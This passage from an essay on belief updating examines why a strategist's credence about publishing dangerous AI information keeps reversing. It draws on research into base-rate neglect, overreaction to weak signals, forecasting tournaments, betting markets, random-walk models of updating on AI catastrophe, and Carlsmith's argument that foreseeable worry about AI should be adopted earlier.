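If the arguments on the two sides cancel out, she is left with what she believed before she heard them, which was a mild presumption against publishing dangerous information. Staying close to the middle could therefore mean a credence of 40% or 45% that publishing helps, which would fit her record as well as 50% would.

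### Convincing arguments and selected arguments

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar experience in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He was convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world, then by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he could not tell sound arguments from unsound ones on such subjects, so he was better off ignoring how convincing they felt and deferring to specialists.

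To illustrate his point, suppose the analyst finds 90% of the arguments she meets for true conclusions convincing, and 80% of those for false conclusions. A convincing argument is then 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as probable if its conclusion is true, so it should raise her confidence in the conclusion from 50% to about 53%. If her confidence rises to 90%, she is updating as though she found only 10% of arguments for false conclusions convincing.

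Alexander's remedy has a drawback, because someone who ignores convincing arguments will also ignore the correct ones. It is also harder to apply in AI strategy than in ancient history, since the specialists a strategist would defer to may be reversing their own views in response to the same arguments.

Even a good judge of arguments can go wrong if someone else chooses which ones she hears. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in two essays, *The Bottom Line* and *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, using a character he calls the clever arguer. The arguer's job is to sell one of two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. He mentions the signs that favour his box and leaves out the rest. Every sign he mentions may be genuine, but a listener still has to allow for how he picked them.

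The allowance can be large. Suppose ten considerations bear on publishing, and each independently points in favour with a probability of 60% if publishing helps and 40% if it harms. If three considerations drawn at random all point in favour, they multiply the odds that publishing helps by (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4, which should take the analyst from 50% to 77%. But an advocate with time for three points can make the same speech whenever at least three of the ten are favourable. That happens 99% of the time if publishing helps and 83% of the time if it harms, so the speech multiplies the odds by only 1.19 and should take her from 50% to 54%.

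A deliberation ladder can involve this kind of selection even if every writer is honest. A consideration that overturns the prevailing conclusion makes a better essay than another reason to believe what readers already accept. If writers choose their subjects that way, readers will see arguments for alternating sides whether the intervention helps or harms, so they will learn very little from another good counterargument. This is a conjecture about what people choose to publish, but it would explain why the analyst can predict which side the next argument will favor.

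### Base-rate neglect

Psychologists and economists have identified two more specific errors that would make a person's credence move too much. One is base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to prior beliefs when new evidence arrives.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky launched research on base-rate neglect with an experiment in which people read a short description of a man and judged how probable it was that he was an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told one group that the description had been drawn at random from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another group that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. However informative the description was, the odds on "engineer" should have been about 5.4 times as high in the first group. Averaged over five descriptions, the two groups answered 55% and 50%, so the odds were only 1.2 times as high.

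Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, work out what happens when someone makes this error again and again. Their model amounts to

new odds = (old odds)^α × likelihood ratio

A Bayesian has an α of 1 and multiplies their prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Someone who neglects base rates has a lower α, and at α = 0 they ignore their earlier view completely.

Suppose the analyst starts at 50% and hears four arguments on alternating sides, each favoring its side 3 to 1. The first argument raises her odds to 3. With an α of 0.5, the second lowers them to √3 × 1/3 = 0.58, a credence of 37%.

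| After argument | Bayesian | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (for) | 75% | 75% |
| 2 (against) | 50% | 37% |
| 3 (for) | 75% | 70% |
| 4 (against) | 50% | 33% |

The Bayesian never comes to think that publishing is harmful, because the second argument only cancels the first. The analyst halves the weight of every earlier argument whenever she hears a new one, so the second outweighs the first and she reverses her verdict every time. After four more arguments, an argument has a sixteenth of its original weight, so her credence mostly reflects whatever she read last.

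She also cannot settle the question by reading more. Even endless 3 to 1 arguments on the same side would never take her above 90%, whereas ten would make a Bayesian practically certain. A weak argument in favour can also lower her credence. If she starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, a 1.5 to 1 argument moves her odds to √9 × 1.5 = 4.5, or 82%, because discounting her earlier evidence lowers her odds more than the new argument raises them.

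Benjamin and colleagues describe a trap for such a person if she expects to process future evidence correctly. She keeps paying for more information because she believes it will soon make her sure enough to act, but it never does. Cheaper information can therefore leave her worse off. Someone who postpones a decision about an AI intervention until they have read a few more essays could be in the same position.

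The result also depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose the analyst gives 50% to "publishing helps", 25% to "it harms by feeding a race" and 25% to "it harms by showing others what to build". If she hears something uninformative, the formula with α = 0.5 raises her credence in harm from 50% to 59%, only because she lists harm under two headings. Arguments in AI strategy often consist of a newly described way for an intervention to help or harm, so a long enough list on one side could shift her credence toward that side without any evidence.

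On average, though, people who neglect base rates hold beliefs that are too moderate, which doesn't fit well with an analyst who is 90% sure at every rung. To swing between 10% and 90%, a Bayesian needs arguments with a likelihood ratio of 81 to 1. Someone with an α of 0.5 needs 27 to 1, and even someone who forgets everything before the latest argument needs 9 to 1. So base-rate neglect can explain the reversals, but for swings this wide, each argument must also have looked very strong to her.

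### Overinference from weak signals

A second error concerns the strength of the new evidence. Augenblick and colleagues start from the observation that people often know which way a piece of news points without knowing how much it is worth. A good poll helps a candidate, but by how much? People who are unsure shade their guess towards a typical strength, so they treat weak news as stronger than it is and strong news as weaker. In the model,

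perceived strength = k × S^β

where S is the size of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With β below 1, perceived strength rises more slowly than true strength.

To test this, they ran an online experiment with 500 people in March 2021. A computer picked one of two decks of cards at random and showed participants the suit of one card from it. One deck had more diamonds, and the other had more spades in the same proportion. The split ranged from almost even to about 95 to 5. Participants then estimated the probability that the computer had picked each deck. If 60% of the cards in one deck were spades and the card was a spade, the correct answer for that deck was 60%.

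When the correct answer was below 60%, participants moved too far from 50%, treating the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong. They made no clear error between 60% and two-thirds, and above that they moved too little. In their working paper, Augenblick and colleagues estimate a k of 0.88 and a β of 0.76, and put the switch from overreaction to underreaction at a correct answer of 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 to 1. With these values, a card that should move a person to 52.5% moves them to 53.8%, and one that should move them to 95% moves them only to 88%.

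Seventy-two people saw a card from an evenly split deck, and 69 of them answered exactly 50%, so a reluctance to answer "50%" does not explain the result. Participants who did better on a short test of careful reasoning made smaller errors in both directions, and both kinds of error shrank for everyone as the rounds went on. When participants could buy cards before guessing, most bought cards too weak to be worth the price, while 81% bought too few of the strongest ones.

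These findings partly answer the objection that decades of experiments have found people too slow to change their minds, rather than too quick. A survey of the field calls underinference "by far the dominant direction of bias". But in the 21 papers it covers on this type of task, every signal was right at least 60% of the time. In that range, people do underreact or make no clear error.

A follow-up with different starting probabilities produced the same pattern, along with modest base-rate neglect. The pattern also appeared in a less artificial study, in which 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chances at successive points in an imaginary game. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted in the fourth, when it is strong evidence.

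Slightly exaggerating an argument's strength can change the analyst's conclusion. Suppose she is 45% confident in publishing and meets an argument for it with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to 1. A Bayesian would move to 49.5% and still be against publishing. With the experimental values, she treats the ratio as 1.27 to 1, moves to 51% and reverses her position.

However, exaggeration alone is a less reliable source of reversals than base-rate neglect. If a Bayesian starts at 50%, her log odds are the sum of the strengths of all the arguments, with arguments against counted as negative. Someone who starts at the same point but doubles every strength doubles the sum without changing its sign. Her credences are too extreme and move too much, but she reverses exactly when a Bayesian would. She reverses more often than a Bayesian when she starts away from 50%, as in the example above, or when she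 exaggerates some arguments more than others. After one argument worth 5 to 1 in favour, it takes nine opposing arguments worth 1.2 to 1 to reverse a Bayesian's view. With the experimental values, it takes six to reverse hers, because she undervalues the strong argument and overvalues each of the weak ones.

### Forecasters of world events

The large body of evidence closest to AI policy comes from a forecasting study that ran from 2011 to 2014. In it, 3,408 volunteers gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. The organisers recruited them through scientific and professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, and urged them to keep their forecasts up to date. Augenblick and Rabin added the actual outcome to the end of each belief stream and got the normalised ratio of 1.20 mentioned earlier. The excess is far too large to be due to chance, and 64% of the forecasters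 showed excess movement.

Forecasters' excess movement in one half of the year correlated at 0.23 with their excess movement in the other half. Among those who made more assessments than average, the correlation was 0.71. It would be zero for Bayesians, so excess movement looks like a lasting trait. If AI strategists resemble these forecasters, some will reverse repeatedly on one intervention after another, whatever the merits.

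Reporting noise could account for the whole excess only if the random error in a forecast near 50% had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. A forecaster who steadily believed 50% would then report less than 37% or more than 63% about a third of the time. Augenblick and Rabin consider that implausible, and it does seem like a lot of error for educated volunteers, although the organisers paid them for taking part and not for accuracy. Some of the excess may still be noise. The stability of the trait doesn't rule this out, because some forecasters may report carelessly all year.

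The size of the effect is a bigger problem for the overreaction reading. For a person who starts at 50%, an extra 20% on the movement budget is 0.05, enough for about one more swing between 40% and 60%. The analyst's four wide swings added up to 2.56. On this evidence, typical forecasters do overreact, but far too little to move as much as she did, so she would have to be an extreme case.

The ratio was higher, at 1.32, when Augenblick and Rabin left out the final outcomes. That figure may be the better guide to AI strategy, where many questions stay open, but the excess is still modest.

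A small error in each update would be enough to produce ratios like these. In simulations with twenty signals that were each right 75% of the time, an α of 0.95 gave a ratio of 1.14 and an α of 0.85 gave 1.66. Overstating every signal's log odds by 15% gave 1.16. If the cause is base-rate neglect, total movement depends strongly on how many updates a person makes, because someone whose beliefs never settle keeps accumulating movement as long as evidence arrives.

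Base-rate neglect makes people less certain than a Bayesian would be, while treating signals as stronger than they are makes people more certain. Telling the two apart this way requires knowing what a Bayesian would have believed, which nobody knows for AI strategy.

The 518% ratio that Brown and Chan found for wage expectations is much larger but harder to interpret. It comes from 2,459 Americans who answered a survey two or three times, four months apart. Most had jobs and were not looking for another, and only 3.5% of the responses came from unemployed people, which means many people described offers they were not seeking. Each survey also asked about the best offer in the next four months, so the period changed each time. Movement and uncertainty reduction should match across such questions only if the person's prospects stay the same, and a promotion or a downturn in their industry would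 change them. Brown and Chan cite an analysis of the same survey by other economists, who found that expectations rose by 47 cents for each extra dollar in a wage offer, against a Bayesian benchmark of 16 cents. Both results suggest overreaction, but 518% is not a reliable measure of its size.

### Baseball and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin also examined probabilities from a computer algorithm and a betting market, because excess movement in every set of probabilities might point to a flaw in the test.

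| Source of probabilities | Questions | Probabilities | Movement ÷ uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters | 291 events | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs algorithm | 11,753 baseball games | 926,083 | 0.93 |
| Betfair market | 286,257 sports events | 7,422,530 | 1.05 |

Fangraphs, a baseball statistics website, estimates each team's chance of winning after every play from how often teams in similar situations won in the past. Its probabilities moved slightly too little. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that baseball may have changed over the decade of games the algorithm draws on. If a late lead is safer than it used to be, the algorithm will raise the leading team's chances too little. They also note that the algorithm may treat all games with the same current score alike, however the teams got there. Too much or too little movement can therefore come from how someone builds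 a forecast, without any of the psychology described above.

The Betfair result is a stronger objection to the idea that people generally overreact. Betfair is a British exchange where people bet against each other, and the odds imply a probability for each outcome. The ratio fell from 1.05 to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin removed trades smaller than 1% of the average, which seemed to add only noise, and to 1.004 when they removed those below 10%. The bettors had real money at stake and got quick feedback, and the odds they collectively set moved almost exactly as much as they should have.

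A market can be more rational than the people in it. If one bettor overreacts to a player's injury, others can profit by betting against him, and their bets push the odds back. Augenblick and Rabin raise the possibility that markets dampen individual overreaction this way. A strategist who revises her opinion in private lacks this correction because nobody is trading against her.

The average also hides two errors that offset each other. Augenblick and colleagues studied sports betting again, using data on about 260,000 events, and added roughly twenty years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An option's price depends on where the index will stand on a fixed date, so a set of option prices implies probabilities for its future level. The researchers couldn't observe the strength of each piece of news, so they used the time left until the outcome instead.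 Today's news is usually weak evidence of where the index will be in three months and strong evidence of where it will be tomorrow.

In both markets, probabilities moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. For the options, the switch happened roughly two weeks before expiry. Until then, the implied probabilities went back and forth while uncertainty barely fell. Option prices also reflect how much investors dislike risk, so they are an imperfect record of belief, but the sports data and the experiments show the same pattern, which makes it more credible.

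### Whether a strategic argument is a weak signal

Most questions about AI interventions won't be answered for a long time, if ever. The analogy with the markets suggests that news about them is weak and that people overreact to it. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured how people respond to arguments about strategy.

Several features of such arguments support the inference. People can usually tell which side an argument supports, but they find it hard to say how much it should count, and Augenblick and colleagues expect people to overrate weak evidence under those conditions. If somebody would probably have produced an argument whether or not its conclusion was true, the argument is also unlikely to favor that conclusion by as much as 1.8 to 1, the strength at which participants stopped overreacting to cards. The analyst could ask how much more often she would expect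 to meet a convincing case that publishing feeds a race if publishing were harmful than if it were not. If she would expect to meet one either way, the argument is weak, however ingenious it is.

Other features count against this view. It may be unclear which way an argument points. Someone who has already changed their mind several times knows that an apparent reason against an intervention may become a reason for it once they take another consideration into account. When people are unsure which way a signal points, the same theory generally predicts that they react too little, because they lean towards not changing their beliefs at all. Complexity may have a similar effect. In *Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty*, Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich gave professional inflation forecasts to 1,036 Americans and found that people changed their expectations less when the presentation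 was more complicated. Arguments in AI strategy are often far more complicated than an inflation forecast.

Whether people overreact can also depend on how a question is worded. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) reports experiments in which participants underreacted to signals when inferring an underlying state but overreacted to the same signals when forecasting a future outcome. "Does publishing lower the risk?" resembles the first task and "What will happen if companies publish?" resembles the second, and an analyst may switch between them without noticing. Yucheng Liang, one of the economists behind the study, says in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement that economists have never agreed on why people underreact in some settings and overreact in others.

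Even if strategic arguments are weak signals, the error measured with cards is too small to explain the analyst's widest swings. Participants treated the weakest cards as twice as strong as they were, which turns odds of 1.05 to 1 into about 1.1 to 1. The analyst's swings require arguments that look like at least 9 to 1, and on the fitted curve an argument that looks that strong is worth about 28 to 1. A person who swings between 10% and 90% on weak arguments must therefore be making a cruder mistake than the participants did, such as treating an advocate's selected points as a fair sample or mistaking a feeling of conviction for proof. The laboratory errors better explain a person whose estimate stays near 50%, where exaggerating by a few percentage points is enough to change the verdict.

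## The view that frequent reversals are a normal part of learning

A person whose estimate stays near 50% may reverse often without making an error. Suppose the analyst is 49% confident that publishing helps, and she hears an argument in favour with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 to 1. Bayes' rule takes her to 51%. An equally strong argument against publishing takes her back to 49%. She has reversed her verdict twice by giving two weak arguments the weight they deserve, and to avoid reversing she would have had to ignore one of them.

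Close questions are probably common in AI strategy, because they are the ones people keep arguing about. Once almost everyone is 95% sure that an intervention helps, there is little left to discuss. A person's count of reversals may therefore reflect how close the question is, and it is weak evidence about their reasoning unless their credences are also recorded.

### A rational reasoner who reverses a hundred times

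*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft of their published paper, gives an extreme case. It extends their example of the politician who loses if he commits a gaffe by adding an opponent who also loses if he commits one. The two take turns, and each day the politician whose turn it is has a small probability φ of committing a gaffe and losing the election.

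Let x be a politician's chance of winning at the start of his own turn, in a campaign with a very long time to run. To win, he has to get through the day, which has a probability of 1 − φ. He is then in the position his opponent was in that morning, with a chance of 1 − x. So x = (1 − φ)(1 − x), which gives

x = (1 − φ) / (2 − φ)

If φ, the chance of a gaffe each day, is 1 in 1,000, a politician's chance of winning is 999/1999 on the morning of his turn and 1000/1999 once he has survived it. It drops back to 999/1999 after his opponent survives the next day. These values lie on either side of one half, so an observer who reports only which politician she expects to win will change her answer every day until one of them makes a gaffe. The probability of a hundred days without a gaffe is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or just over 90%. A perfect Bayesian would therefore very probably reverse her verdict a hundred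 times in a row, with a total movement of only 0.000025.

She can even predict each reversal. On the morning of his turn, she is 99.9% sure that she will favour him by the evening. This is consistent with the martingale rule because the 1 in 1,000 chance that her credence will fall to zero balances the likely rise of 1/1999.

The analyst could be in a similar position if two reviewers took turns each week, one looking for a fatal flaw in the case for publishing and the other looking for one in the case against. Each week without a discovery would slightly strengthen the case just checked. If the chance of finding a flaw was 1 in 1,000, she could reverse her view every week for two years without making a mistake. But she would have no reason to change her actions every week. If the possible good and harm from publishing were equal, a credence of 1000/1999 in the case for publishing would make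 its expected benefit about 0.05% of the amount at stake, which even a small drawback to switching could outweigh.

Wider swings make a long run of reversals much less likely. With a gaffe probability of 1/4, the observer's credence alternates between 43% and 57%, and she can expect three reversals before a gaffe. With a probability of 1/3, it alternates between 40% and 60%, and she can expect two, the most that the crossing bound allows. The chance of a hundred reversals in a row is then about 1 in 400 quadrillion.

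### How often a credence should move

Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* models changes in belief as a random walk. Suppose a person's probability of an AI catastrophe starts at 50% and moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0 or 100%. Each step adds 0.0001 of movement, and the expected total is 0.25, so the person should expect 2,500 steps. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five steps a week.

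Kwa applied this walk to the probability of catastrophe, but it can also describe the analyst's credence that publishing helps. Each time a walk with one-point steps leaves 50%, it has a 1 in 50 chance of reaching certainty before it returns. It therefore returns 49 times on average. After half of those returns it crosses to the other side, so the analyst reverses 24.5 times on average. The same calculation works for larger steps.

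| Size of step | Expected steps from 50% | Expected reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,500 | 24.5 |
| 5 points | 100 | 4.5 |
| 10 points | 25 | 2 |

By this standard, four reversals are normal for someone whose estimate moves in five-point steps, as long as the reversals are narrow and around 50%.

In reply to Kwa, Lawrence Chan objected that evidence may arrive in a few large pieces. He imagined someone who gives a 50% chance to a catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, and thinks the danger will then be over. This person's only evidence is whether the catastrophe has happened. If it never does, their credence falls by 50 percentage points over 520 weeks, an average of 0.096 points a week. Their credence changes by more than one point in a week only if the catastrophe occurs, so the expected number of such weeks is 0.5, and they would hardly ever reverse.

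Chan also pointed out that averages can mislead. Someone who starts at 1% will take 99 one-point steps on average, but half the time the walk ends at zero on the first step. He was wary of applying this kind of mathematics to beliefs in general. He recalled that the writer Nassim Taleb had started from a similar model and concluded that FiveThirtyEight's election forecasts were obviously wrong, which Chan considered absurd.

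Other readers objected that Kwa had no basis for choosing a random walk, since the martingale rule allows changes of any size. One expected the probability of a distant event to decline steadily as its deadline approached, with occasional large rises. Kwa replied that his conclusion didn't need a pure random walk. The S&P 500 is known for sudden large moves, yet it often moves 1% in a week and moves 10% in a week only a couple of times a decade. He guessed that most weeks have more than 0.6 times the market's average weekly variance, which would make the typical weekly change well over half of what a pure random walk with the same long-term variance would produce.

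Kwa and Chan then discussed this and published a joint statement. They agreed that some models, though not Chan's example, imply a change of at least one point in most weeks. But they thought a sufficiently smart reasoner would almost never be in the position Chan described, because they would find some evidence before the outcome. Occasional jumps of ten points are also compatible with many small changes, provided the jumps account for less than half the expected movement. At exactly half, a person starting from 50% could still expect 1,250 one-point steps, more than two a week for ten years. Kwa believed that people can reasonably make many small updates about AI. Chan was unsure whether that applied to most people, though he found it plausible for those who learn a lot about AI in an average week. Both advised against deliberately trying to make such updates, and they acknowledged that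 people's moods also affect their beliefs.

One reader used the same mathematics to conclude that he was updating "too much". He had noticed that his probability of catastrophe often moved by five points within one to three weeks, and he calculated that he should expect about a hundred such moves in ten years, or ten a year. At his rate, he would make between 170 and 520 moves in a decade and accumulate between 0.43 and 1.3 of movement. That is more than the expected 0.25, but still below 1.31, the lower of the single-stream cutoffs. His conclusion also assumes that the question will take ten years to settle. If it were going to be settled in four, he should expect 25 moves a year, or about one every two weeks, which is close to what he reported.

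### Ten considerations in random order

Unlike a random walk, the following model includes individual considerations, so it can show how much a person's belief should move when they find one. Suppose ten considerations bear on whether publishing helps. Each contributes a positive or negative amount, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero in which about two-thirds of values lie between −1 and +1. Publishing helps if the ten contributions add up to more than zero. The analyst discovers them one at a time in random order, measures each one correctly and bases her verdict on the running total.

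Her verdict flips when the next contribution has the opposite sign to the running total and is larger. After k considerations, the running total has a typical size of √k and the next contribution has a typical size of 1. If we plot the total divided by √k on one axis and the next contribution on the other, the possible cases form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction. The cases that flip the verdict fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(1/√k), so their share of the full circle is

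chance of a reversal at step k + 1 = arctan(1/√k) / π

The second consideration has a 25% chance of reversing her verdict, the fifth has a 15% chance and the tenth has a 10% chance. All nine chances add up to about 1.3 expected reversals. She has a 35% chance of never reversing. With a hundred considerations instead of ten, she could expect 5.7 reversals.

These reversals are part of getting closer to the truth. Her verdict has a 60% chance of being right after one consideration, 72% after four and 90% after nine, and at every stage she does best by following the running total. If she stuck to her first verdict to appear consistent, her chance of being right would stay at 60%.

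How confident she should be depends on what she hasn't found yet. With k considerations known, the other 10 − k will add an unknown amount that averages zero and has a typical size of √(10 − k). If S is the running total, the right credence that publishing helps is

credence = Φ(S / √(10 − k))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. Suppose the first four contributions are +1, −2, +2 and −2. The table compares a calibrated reasoner with someone who reads the same running total but ignores the considerations still to come.

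| Contribution | Running total | Calibrated credence | Credence if she ignores the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 63% | 90% |
| −2 | −1 | 36% | 10% |
| +2 | +1 | 65% | 90% |
| −2 | −1 | 34% | 10% |
| **Movement from 50%** | | **0.26** | **2.08** |

Both people reach the same verdict at every step and reverse it three times. The calibrated reasoner's beliefs have already moved about as much as a person starting at 50% should expect in total, with six considerations still to come. But her record isn't suspicious, because a rational person has up to a 30% chance of crossing between 40% and 60% three times. Her overconfident colleague has crossed between 10% and 90% three times, which a rational person has at most a 1 in 729 chance of doing, and has just passed the strictest proved cutoff for movement.

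To be at 90% with a running total of +1, the colleague must be reasoning as though only about 0.6 of a consideration were left. With nine left, a calibrated reasoner would be that confident in either direction only if the first contribution were larger than 3.8 in size, which would happen on about 1 question in 8,000. High confidence becomes more reasonable later, and after five considerations the calibrated credence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Large swings are rare even late in the process. Someone who is correctly at 90% after eight considerations has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dropping to 10% or lower after the ninth.

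The more considerations remain undiscovered, the less each one she finds should move her. If there were a hundred considerations in all, the same four contributions would take the calibrated reasoner to 54%, 46%, 54% and 46%, with a total movement of 0.02. This is the best defence of a strategist who keeps reversing on a subject where much remains unknown, but it applies only if the strategist's credence has stayed close to 50%.

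Such a history is still uncommon in the model, where the probability of reversing at each of the second, third and fourth considerations is only about 2%. A few people will do this by chance, but chance is a poor explanation if one person does it on question after question.

### What the model assumes

The assumption of random order matters most. If writers favour considerations that overturn the prevailing view, reversals will be more common than the model predicts, and the analyst should stay closer to 50% than the table suggests. If people instead tend to discover the largest considerations early, the remaining ones will be small, so she can be more confident after a few steps and should reverse less often.

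The model also adds the contributions, although crucial considerations often interact. In Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder, the claim that responsible people already lead the field weakens the earlier argument for helping them develop the technology first. An argument that can cancel or reverse several others has a larger effect than a typical contribution, so someone who expects to encounter one should be less confident than the formula implies.

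It is also generous to assume that the analyst measures each argument's contribution correctly. An analyst who is unsure how much an argument should count is more uncertain overall, which should also keep her closer to the middle. If she systematically exaggerates the latest argument, some of her reversals will be errors that the model leaves out.

Finally, the calibrated reasoner knows that there are ten considerations and how large they tend to be, but a real strategist knows neither. If she thinks there could be anywhere from ten to a hundred, her credence after the first contribution of +1 should be between 54% and 63%, so even a rough guess at the number rules out a credence of 90%. To use the model, she still needs some expectation about the considerations she hasn't discovered, which is harder to justify for those she has never conceived of.

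### Forecasters who revise often

Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence on whether good judges change their minds often. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 people who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2015. The 481 questions stayed open for a median of 81 days, and forecasters could revise whenever they liked. The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

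The researchers used half of the questions each person answered to sort people by how often they revised and by the average size of their revisions. They then compared the groups' accuracy on the other half.

| Revisions | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

Frequent revisers did better than infrequent ones whether their revisions were small or large. They started out no more accurate than other people, but their last forecasts were much better, which suggests they were learning from new information. People who re-entered their old forecast instead of changing it tended to be less accurate. These results support the view that changing one's mind often can be a sign of good judgment.

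The study does not support swings between 10% and 90%, because the revisions it measured were much smaller on average. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that "accurate forecasters are not flip-floppers". The average revision was 20 percentage points, and among superforecasters, the 2% with the best scores each season, it was 11. On the excess movement test, forecasters who made small revisions had an average excess of 0.006 per question, which was not clearly different from zero, while those who made large revisions had an average excess of 0.074.

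Even the small and frequent group provides only indirect support for repeated reversals. "Frequent" meant more than 1.6 forecasts per question, including the original one, so many of these people revised once or twice. The study also counted changes of probability whether or not the forecaster's verdict changed. A forecaster who goes from 10% to 15% and then to 12% has revised twice without ever thinking the event likely. Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question, or one revision of about 11 points every three or four weeks. Those revisions are much larger and less frequent than the weekly changes of one or two points that Kwa, relaying Chan, attributed to them.

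Shrinking her updates would not by itself make a strategist more accurate. The people who made small revisions were more accurate from their first forecast and had less to correct. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with all revisions up to 30% smaller, Brier scores got worse by as much as 4%. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%. The organisers also randomly assigned some forecasters to a one-hour course on base rates and on combining conflicting sources, which did improve accuracy. These forecasters' revisions were 12% smaller than other people's, although the course never told anyone to make smaller revisions. The researchers estimate that the smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the course's effect on accuracy.

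These forecasters also answered questions whose outcomes were soon known, and they could see their scores throughout the season. A strategist who has revised her view of publishing ten times has no such scores for judging whether her latest view is better than her first.

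## The view that beliefs about AI move too little

A strategist without scores can still ask what she expects to believe later, and whether she should believe it now. Carlsmith thinks many people fail this check. Although they agree that AI will keep improving, they stay fairly calm until a company releases a better model, and then become much more worried. If they expected the improvement, they should have learned little from its arrival, so their earlier credence in a catastrophe was probably too low.

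### The arithmetic of foreseeable worry

In Carlsmith's main example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Her credence today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. But if someone asks her today, before she has seen such a model, she may just say 10%. Or she may consider both cases but imagine the frightening one too faintly, put the chance of catastrophe in that case at only 20%, and arrive at 18%. As with any foreseeable change of mind, someone could exploit the gap by betting with her.

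The limit on growing credences is strict for people who start low. Someone at 1% can give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, which allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%. (Thorstad has since called his figure too generous, and he doubts that such estimates are a good method at all.)

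The same limit applies to people waiting for a particular sign. Suppose someone plans to keep their credence below 1 in 1,000 until leading journals take the argument seriously. If they think there is a 10% chance of this happening, and that it would raise their credence above 1%, their credence should already be above 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000.

A reader of the essay noticed that the rule about multiples doesn't work for falling credences. Someone at 10% can give a 60% chance to dropping to 5%, as long as they give a 40% chance to rising to 17.5%. So a person with a low credence can consistently think it will probably halve, but can't consistently think it will probably double.

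Carlsmith applies this reasoning to himself. In a 2021 report, he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the kind of AI that could cause one would be developed. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is developed. His estimates therefore implied that he would still be 92% confident of survival when faced with machines more capable than humans in science, strategy and persuasion. On reflection, he expected to be more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

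The doubling is weak evidence of a mistake, since a rational person at 5% can have up to a 50% chance of reaching 10%. The mismatch between his 8% and the fear he expected to feel is better evidence, because he could have noticed it on the day he wrote the report. He doesn't think his old estimate should have limited how far he raised it. Someone who discovers that an estimate was far too low should say "oops" and change it, even if that makes them look like they were a bad Bayesian before.

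### When rising worry is consistent

A low credence can still be likely to rise. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, in which a passenger is on a boat heading down a river. She gives an 80% chance to a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall will be big enough to kill her, so her credence that a waterfall will kill her is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign a mile downstream confirming this. She has an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising her credence to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign and lowering it to zero.

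Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably survivable may be in the same position, and should expect to grow more worried as it approaches. But the passenger's expected rise is only two points. If she passes the place where the sign would have been and her estimate jumps to 50%, she either learned something else on the way or never believed her 10%.

This kind of lag can produce either a positive or a negative result on the excess movement test. If someone at 1% will predictably rise to 10%, her expected excess is (2 × 0.01 − 1) × (0.01 − 0.10) = +0.088, so she seems to move too much. If someone at 70% will predictably rise to 90%, the expected excess is −0.08, and a negative value is the sign of entrenchment, which researchers also look for in language models. A positive result can therefore come from overreaction to the latest news or from earlier failure to use what the person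 already knew. Later changes in the belief can help distinguish the two, because an overreaction tends to fade, whereas a person who has caught up has no reason to go back.

### Why feeling lags behind argument

Carlsmith thinks people often accept a conclusion without it feeling real to them. Early in his work on AI risk, he could picture the burnt cities of a nuclear war but had no comparable picture of an AI catastrophe. He compares this to young men who know that war is terrible and still enlist in high spirits, and to people who know they will die but live differently once a doctor shows them the scans.

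His clearest example concerns a different belief, that he might be living in a simulation. In April 2023 he felt more inclined to think so after reading a paper about 25 AI agents living in a simulated town. But a friend had predicted such simulations months earlier, and he had agreed, so his gut feeling shifted in response to evidence he already expected.

Expecting to be more afraid later is not always a reason to be more afraid now. Someone with a flying phobia knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once she boards, and she should ignore the jump. Carlsmith regards whether to defer to one's later self as a judgment call. He trusts his later self on AI because that self will have seen more, and says he would also defer to it if it turned out to be calmer. But if people overreact to impressive demonstrations, adopting the reaction in advance would make them overreact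 sooner.

One reader objected that a future feeling can't inform anybody today, and that only present reasons for expecting that feeling matter. That seems right. Imagining the future model adds no evidence, but it is useful if it makes someone apply evidence she already has, such as a trend she accepts.

### Months of debate with little movement

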